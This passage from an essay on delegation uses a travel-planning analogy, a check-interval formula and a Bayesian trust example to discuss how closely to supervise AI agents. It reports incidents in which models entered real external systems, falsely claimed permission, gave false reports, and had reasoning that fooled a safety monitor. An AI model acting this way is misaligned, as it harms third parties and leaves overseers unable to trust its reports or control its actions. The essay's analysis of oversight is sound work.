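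If information comes late, repair may be the only correction left. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July and found three the next day, the earliest from April. At first it could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. OpenAI then added more monitoring of its agents, and Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

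How often to look depends on how quickly damage builds up. Suppose a check takes the manager k minutes, the delegate takes a wrong turn λ times an hour on average, and each hour on the wrong course adds d minutes of repairs. If she checks every T hours, a wrong turn lasts T/2 hours on average before she sees it, so the cost per hour is

k/T + λdT/2

The total time spent on checks and repairs is lowest when the interval between checks is T = √(2k/λd), where k is the length of a check, λ is the rate of wrong turns, and d is the repair time for each hour lost. With a three-minute check, one wrong turn every 50 hours and 10 minutes of repairs for each hour lost, she should check about every five and a half hours. If each lost hour takes four times as long to repair, she should check twice as often. The formula doesn't apply when one action does all the damage, such as buying six non-refundable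 tickets, because she has to see that action before it happens.

The source of the information matters too. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers gave it only the actions, it flagged about 50%. A manager likewise learns more from the booking confirmations than from an assistant's assurance that all is well. If the assistant's reports may be false, as GPT-6.1 Astra's sometimes were, she needs a source that the assistant doesn't write.

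If she does ask the assistant, "Who approved this fare?" is a better question than "Is this fare all right?", because the wording affects the answer. The researchers interrupted replays of the Opus 4.7 incident to ask whether the model had permission to access the company's system, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it had none.

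Asking early also helps. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, that share had fallen to about 15%.

### How the delegate adjusts its own discretion

The delegate can also change the level. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, call the adjustment of autonomy "bilateral" because either party can make it, and bidirectional because it can increase or reduce autonomy. A delegator adjusts the delegate's autonomy when her trust in it is in crisis. A delegate adjusts its own when it disagrees with how much the delegator trusts it, because it is more or less confident than she is in its ability or in the circumstances.

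An assistant who has permission to book any train might narrow that discretion when unions announce a strike by sending the manager two plans and asking her to choose. Even a competent assistant may do this because they doubt that anyone can predict which trains will run. If the railway cancels the train while the manager is on a plane, an assistant might widen their discretion by spending 60 euros over the budget on the last flight that would get the team there.

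Falcone and Castelfranchi also count the right to reopen the terms of a task as part of autonomy. If two assistants have the same budget, the one who may reply "That won't buy six seats, can we raise it?" has more autonomy. Giving a delegate this right is a small burden on the delegator, and the delegate then has less need to widen the terms without permission.

Narrowing usually only takes extra time, while widening uses authority that nobody granted. Widening is easiest to defend when the delegator is out of reach, waiting would ruin the result, the delegator can reverse the step, and the delegate reports it at once. Booking the flight for 60 euros more meets most of these conditions. Opus 4.7 met none of them when it decided that a real company was part of its exercise.

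The research model eventually narrowed its own discretion when it recognised that it had entered a real company's system, declared the company out of scope and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the incident from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its original restraint was apparently luck, so a delegator should not rely on a delegate to limit itself.

Training can make a model more or less willing to stop. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure, while the other skipped those tasks and was also penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour. In a later experiment, a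 version trained on more exercises of this general kind scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Because the two original versions differed in more than one way, we can't tell from comparing them whether the penalty for questions did any harm. But the employees' preference is a reason not to judge a delegate mainly by how rarely it interrupts.

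### Three trips to Lisbon

Suppose the manager has a new assistant and sends the team to Lisbon three times in a year. At first, she thinks the assistant is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful assistant produces an acceptable plan 95% of the time, and a careless one does so 70% of the time. She loses 60 minutes to a bad plan. Checking a plan takes her 9 minutes and catches every bad one before anyone pays.

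| Trip | Record so far | Chance that the assistant is careful | Chance of a bad plan | Expected loss without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 50% | 17.5% | 10.5 minutes |
| Second | One good plan | 58% | 15.6% | 9.4 minutes |
| Third | Two good plans | 65% | 13.8% | 8.3 minutes |

For the first trip, the manager asks for three options and chooses one herself. The assistant recommends the morning train because the team will sleep better, and she would have picked it too. The assistant also asks her about seats and breakfast, so she says that such details need no approval in future.

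For the second trip, the manager gives the assistant a brief with a purpose, a deadline and a budget, and approves the plan before anyone books it. The plan is good, but on the day the railway cancels the train. The assistant moves the team to a later one, and the team misses a dinner that a colleague had arranged. The assistant knew nothing about the dinner, so the manager treats this as a failure of coordination rather than of the assistant's judgement.

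For the third trip, the expected loss without a check is below 9 minutes, so she lets the assistant book without approval. She adds a line: "Tell anyone who is meeting the team if the arrival time changes by more than an hour." The assistant now has more freedom over the plan and less over changes that affect other people. When a strike looks likely, the assistant gives back part of that freedom for this trip by asking her whether to pay more for flights or risk the train.

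The numbers are invented, and skipping the third check saves less than a minute on average, so she would lose little by checking for another trip or two. A bad plan would change her estimate much more than a good one would. If the second plan had been bad, the chance that the assistant was careful would have fallen to 18%, and the expected loss without a check would have risen to 15 minutes. She would then have gone back to choosing from a list.

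The record also applies only to similar trips planned by the same assistant. If a bad plan for a conference of 80 people would waste ten hours of her time, a 13.8% chance of one would mean an expected loss of 83 minutes, so she should check the plan even if checking took an hour. If the assistant were an AI agent and its developer replaced the underlying model, she would have reason to go back to asking for three options.
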